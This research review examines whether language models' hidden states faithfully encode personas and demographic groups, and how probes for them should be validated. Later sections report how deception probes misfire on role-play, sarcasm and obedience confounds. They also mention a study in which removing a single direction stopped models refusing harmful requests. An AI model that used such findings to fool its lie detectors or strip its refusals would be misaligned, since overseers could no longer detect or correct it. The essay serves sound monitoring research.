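Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents by telling the model which group it belongs to. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested whether the base model Mistral-7B arranges such groups internally as real opinions would suggest. The study covers 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The groups fall into six types according to which attributes they combine.

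The real distances come from Pew's American Trends Panel, a series of US opinion surveys. For each question that two groups both answered, Robbani computed the Wasserstein distance between their answers. This is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved along the answer scale when turning one group's distribution of answers into the other's. The distance between two groups is the average of these values over up to 300 questions.

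Robbani described each group in four short prompts and recorded the model's activations at the last token in 1,089 places, including the residual stream at each layer and each of the 1,024 attention heads. The model's distance between two groups is the cosine distance between their activations. Fidelity is the rank correlation between these distances and the survey's, computed within each type of group.

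| Type of group | Best residual-stream layer | Best head, corrected for selection | One fixed head, word similarity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.51 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.59 |
| Education and income | 0.61 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.35 |
| Religion and party | 0.26 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.59 |
| Race and party | 0.34 | 0.41–0.52 | 0.58 |
| Race and ideology | 0.40 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.37 |
| Race and religion | 0.27 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.23 (p = 0.056) |

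To correct for picking the best of so many heads, Robbani chose heads using some of the prompts or groups and scored them on the rest. The fixed head, head 16 of layer 11, had often been among the best. The pattern largely recurred in Qwen3-8B, with a different head.

The last column controls for the similarity of the words that name the groups, the only difference between the prompts. Robbani measured distances between these words with a small sentence encoder and computed a partial correlation. With $m$ for the model's distances, $s$ for the survey's and $w$ for the words',

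$$\rho_{ms\cdot w}=\frac{\rho_{ms}-\rho_{mw}\,\rho_{sw}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{mw}^2)(1-\rho_{sw}^2)}}$$

In five of the six types, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.59 remained. The largest drop, from 0.67 to 0.35, was for education and income, whose labels have a natural order. For these groups, the word distances alone had a correlation of 0.64 with the survey. Solving the formula for $\rho_{mw}$ gives about 0.79, so the head's distances correlate more strongly with the word distances than with the survey.

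When Robbani pooled all six types, centring raised the correlation at layer 17 of the residual stream from 0.185 to 0.301. This improvement was misleading, because centring lowered the correlation within each of the three types checked: from 0.455 to 0.375 for age and party, from 0.490 to 0.454 for education and income, and from 0.072 to 0.033 for race and religion. The pooled gain came from aligning the scales of the different types, not from improving the relevant comparisons within them.

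### Readable, faithfully arranged and used

Robbani separates three properties that studies of simulated respondents often treat as one. Information about groups is readable if a probe can recover each group's answers from the activations. It is faithfully arranged if groups that give similar answers are also close together in activation space. The model uses the information if changing it changes the model's answers.

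Robbani first replaced the entire identity in the prompt to see how much effect there was to explain. On average, this moved the model's predicted answers 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, which is under 2% of the total error of about 0.37. A second estimate, on other questions, gave 3.2% for this model and 3.9% for an instruction-tuned version. Robbani read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters, so identity may matter more in free text.

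Robbani then tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. While the model processed a prompt about one group, Robbani replaced the output of all 32 heads in a layer, at the token stating the identity, with their output for a different group. The control was a patch at a randomly chosen layer. At layer 11, only one type, race and ideology, showed an effect that survived correction for the number of tests. The patch produced 42% of the shift from a full identity swap, even though the model's map of these groups was among the least faithful.

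Saying that the model did not use education and income would be too strong. On the patching questions, swapping the whole identity had a larger effect for this type than for any other, although on the other question set it had the smallest. The identity evidently affected the answers, perhaps through several layers at once, which a patch to a single layer could miss.

Robbani had measured the map's fidelity on prompts that contain only the identity. When a survey question followed, fidelity at the fixed head fell from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income and from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party. Fidelity measured with the question present did not predict the effect of patching either. Distances computed on a persona description may therefore not persist into the reply, which is a reason for persona studies to measure hidden states while the model is answering.

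A probe trained on the fixed head learned mostly about the survey questions, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the head represents group opinion. The probe came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey answers than the model's own answers did, but a prediction that ignored the group and averaged the other groups' answers to the same question did far better. Its error for age and party was 0.133, compared with 0.211 for a probe. On individual questions, the head's probe could hardly rank the groups, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.07, where a perfect reading would reach at least 0.81. A persona probe needs the same baseline, a prediction of behaviour from the question alone.

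### Seven distances as predictors of behaviour

Robbani used real people's answers as the standard. A study of a model's character should instead use the model's own behaviour. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) applied that standard in *PersonaManifold* to about 2,000 personas in three models. For each persona, they averaged the hidden states at the last token of its replies to 40 questions, then subtracted the average for replies without a persona.

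They measured behaviour on 150 other questions about what the persona would do in a given situation. One third of the behavioural distance between two personas comes from how often they chose different options, and two thirds from how much their open-ended answers differed according to a text encoder. Xu and colleagues then formed 10,000 triplets, each with one persona as the anchor, one that behaved much like it and one that behaved very differently. A distance between hidden states scores a success when it places the similar persona nearer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

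| Distance | Correct, multiple choice only | Correct, combined behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 59.8% | 61.5% |
| Euclidean | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| UMAP | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Diffusion map | 63.1% | 65.0% |
| Isomap | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| Geodesic | 65.2% | 68.2% |

Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after whitening, so its gain of about two points over Euclidean distance comes from whitening. Isomap links each persona to its nearest neighbours and measures the shortest route through the network. The geodesic distance also does this, but rescales the space separately around each persona. In all three models, the geodesic distance ranked first on combined behaviour and cosine ranked last.

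The triplets were easy because the similar persona came from the nearest 5% in behaviour and the dissimilar one from the farthest 20%, at least three times as far away. Cosine distance still got nearly four in ten wrong, while an uninformative distance would get half wrong. Cosine distance would presumably do worse on two personas that differ only moderately, which is the usual case in practice.

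Xu and colleagues report no control for the length or wording of the replies. Subtracting the no-persona average removes what a question contributes to every reply, but a terse character would still give short answers to both sets of questions. Its hidden states and its encoded answers could then both resemble those of other terse characters. The multiple-choice column largely avoids this problem on the behavioural side. The distances rank in the same order there, and geodesic distance leads cosine by 5.4 points instead of 6.7, so its advantage probably isn't an artefact of the text encoder.

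We don't yet know whether the hidden states carry any information beyond the text of the replies. A direct test would score the same triplets using the difference in average reply length and a TF-IDF distance between the replies. If either distance also gets 61% of the triplets right, the cosine result can be explained without the model's internals.

### When the behavioural test is the weak part

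A low correlation with behaviour can also result from the choice of behavioural test. *From Associations to Activations* gave eight chat models two word tasks with the same 5,000 nouns. In one, the model picked the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16. In the other, it wrote five associations of its own. Two cues counted as similar if they drew similar responses. This similarity correlated with hidden-state similarity at an average of 0.43 in the first task, but only 0.18 in the second.

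The hidden states were the same in both comparisons. Free responses range over a huge vocabulary, so two related cues may share few of them, which makes the second measure noisy. The usual formula for this loss is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{hidden}}\,R_{\text{behaviour}}}$$

where each $R$ is the reliability of a measure, meaning its correlation with a repeat of itself. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.40. Robbani estimated that perfect fidelity would have appeared as 0.84 to 0.96, so noise explains little of the shortfall there.

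Scores from a judge model add their own uncertainty. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical replies, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. A persona measure validated against one judge may therefore fail against another, even when the replies are the same.

The word study also shows how much of a model's geometry is shared with other models. A model's hidden-state similarities had a correlation of 0.74 with the average from the other seven models, far higher than with its own behaviour. Adding both word tasks to a prediction from other models and standard word vectors raised the variance explained for unseen words only from 56.9% to 58.7%. A persona study could use a similar baseline by testing whether an unrelated model's hidden states for the same replies predict the behaviour equally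 well. If they do, the score reflects what any capable model would represent when processing the text.

Centring helped in this study, unlike in Robbani's, raising the average variance explained from 50.3% to 58.7%. This is possibly because the nouns all appeared in the same kind of prompt, so a single mean suited them. Robbani's mean covered six types of group with different labels, and may not have suited any of them. Centring each type on its own mean would test this explanation.

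### Deception probes and role-play

The hardest tests of this kind have been on deception probes. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, two probes misfired on sarcasm and recited lines. They also flagged at least 87% of answers in a game of "wrong answers only", where nobody is misled. The recited lines were lies from a role-play dataset, such as a student's invented excuse, which the model read out as an actor. When the model instead translated or paraphrased lies from that dataset, the probes flagged fewer than 36% of its replies, so the presence of a lie in the text was not enough to trigger them.

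According to Gupta and colleagues, the probes' developers acknowledge that the probes can respond to the topic of deception rather than to deception itself. The failure may also have arisen partly because the developers trained one of the probes on unfinished statements, while the stress tests averaged its output over entire replies. Gupta and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to other probes or models.

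Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models play 15 characters who hold false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 short answers from these characters and from the default assistant. In the simplest comparison, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a detector that only distinguished the prompts would get a perfect score. They therefore also compared true and false answers placed after the same persona prompt.

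A further test set obedience against truth. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe then compares "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
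| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two rows of the table use the same kinds of training data as the probes that Gupta and colleagues tested. All five earlier designs in the table appear to work until they are tested with the same prompt or in cases where obedience would produce the opposite result. Only one of the eight earlier probes scored above chance on the obedience test, and it had ranked the characters' ordinary answers in reverse order.

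The last row is partly a developer's reply, since Lennart Bürger, a co-author of the paper, helped create the probe in the row above. The new version's training data adds a third subject and, more importantly, examples in which the model is told to answer wrongly. Von Klinski and colleagues designed this data to remove the confounds they test for, so the perfect score on obedience is unsurprising. The improvement from 0.885 to 0.976 on the characters' answers is better evidence. The researchers expect other confounds to remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their confound tests, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

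These two sets of tests differ on what a probe should detect. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest because the character isn't trying to mislead anyone, whereas Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false beliefs as lies because the default assistant knows better and a user would receive the same misinformation. A probe that flags both characters as lying fails the first test and passes the second. Persona researchers face the same choice, and have to decide before looking at the results whether a score should detect the character the model is playing or what the default assistant would say.

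### Why a perfect held-out score can mislead

*The Truth Was Never Gone* uses a small game to isolate the simple cause of the obedience result. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. A probe trained to read the bit from conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

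With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so training on conversations with allies, however many, cannot determine which of them the probe reads. With a rival they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one label is one minus its AUROC for the other. The second probe also had about twice as much training data. The prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it.

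A persona direction can have the same weakness. For example, if the default assistant follows the user's instructions in every training example and the contrasting characters never do, the direction could measure obedience instead of persona. Testing it on held-out examples with the same pattern would not reveal the problem.

The game also shows the risk of building a new direction for each condition. Across 14 versions of the system prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while probes retrained for each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000. On one version, the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the retrained probe 0.080, although both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies. A study that rebuilds its persona direction at every checkpoint could therefore report that the persona had collapsed when only the probe had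 changed.

### A validation sequence

Suppose a researcher has a direction that separates a reckless financial adviser from a cautious one and wants to use it on new conversations. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The direction, layer, token selection and threshold should stay the same in all of them.

**Held-out prompts.** The new data should include different questions and different wordings of both persona prompts, preferably by another writer. New replies to the old prompts are too easy a test. If the score fails on the new data, it depends on the prompts used to build it and can't support claims beyond them. Building the direction from many more wordings may fix this, but the next test will need another set of held-out prompts.

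**Surface-matched negatives.** The wording of these texts suggests the wrong persona, as with the historian who explains "avast". The cautious adviser could quote a reckless tip to criticise it, and the reckless one could write in measured prose with disclaimers. A score that fails on these texts is detecting vocabulary, topic or format. It may still help select conversations for a person to read, but a high value is not evidence of a reckless character. Adding the failed cases to the training data can help, as it did for von Klinski and colleagues, but the researcher then needs new kinds of negatives to test the result.

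**An external criterion.** The score should predict something the model does on other tasks, such as how much of a client's savings it puts into a single share. Fixed choices like this are less noisy than ratings of prose. The score should predict behaviour among conversations with the same system prompt, and do so better than the question, the wording and another model's hidden states do. If it fails, the researcher should repeat the behavioural test to estimate its reliability before interpreting the result. If the repeats disagree, the test cannot show whether the score predicts behaviour. If they agree, the score describes a pattern in the hidden states with no demonstrated link to conduct. A score that predicts behaviour only as well as the wording does is still predictive, but it offers no advantage over reading the transcript.

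**Intervention with matched random directions.** The researcher first swaps the whole persona prompt to see how much the behaviour can change. If it hardly changes, as in Robbani's study, changing the hidden states will be uninformative too. Otherwise, the researcher shifts the hidden states along the direction being tested, by no more than they vary naturally. When Robbani multiplied the patch by five, the answers moved away from the target group's in all three types tested. The researcher then compares the effect with that of random directions of the same length, applied at the same layer and tokens. With 19 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20.

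An intervention should move the model towards the predicted behaviour. With race and religion, patching the fixed head alone moved answers away from the target group's real opinions in all 12 of Robbani's pairs of groups. A rerun with the head's 128 numbers shuffled moved the output about twice as much but in no consistent direction, so the shift away from real opinions depended on the identity information and not on the size of the disturbance. The intervention should also leave unrelated abilities intact. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study that removed one direction from several models. The models then stopped refusing harmful requests but scored nearly as well as before on general benchmarks.

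If intervening on the persona direction changes the behaviour no more than intervening on the random directions, there is no evidence that the model uses the persona direction at that layer. The model may process the information through another pathway or represent it in several places. The score can still work as a detector, because the direction that best predicts a behaviour can differ from the one that best changes it. A successful intervention shows that the model responds to the direction, as it does to the Assistant Axis, but does not compensate for a failure on the matched negatives.
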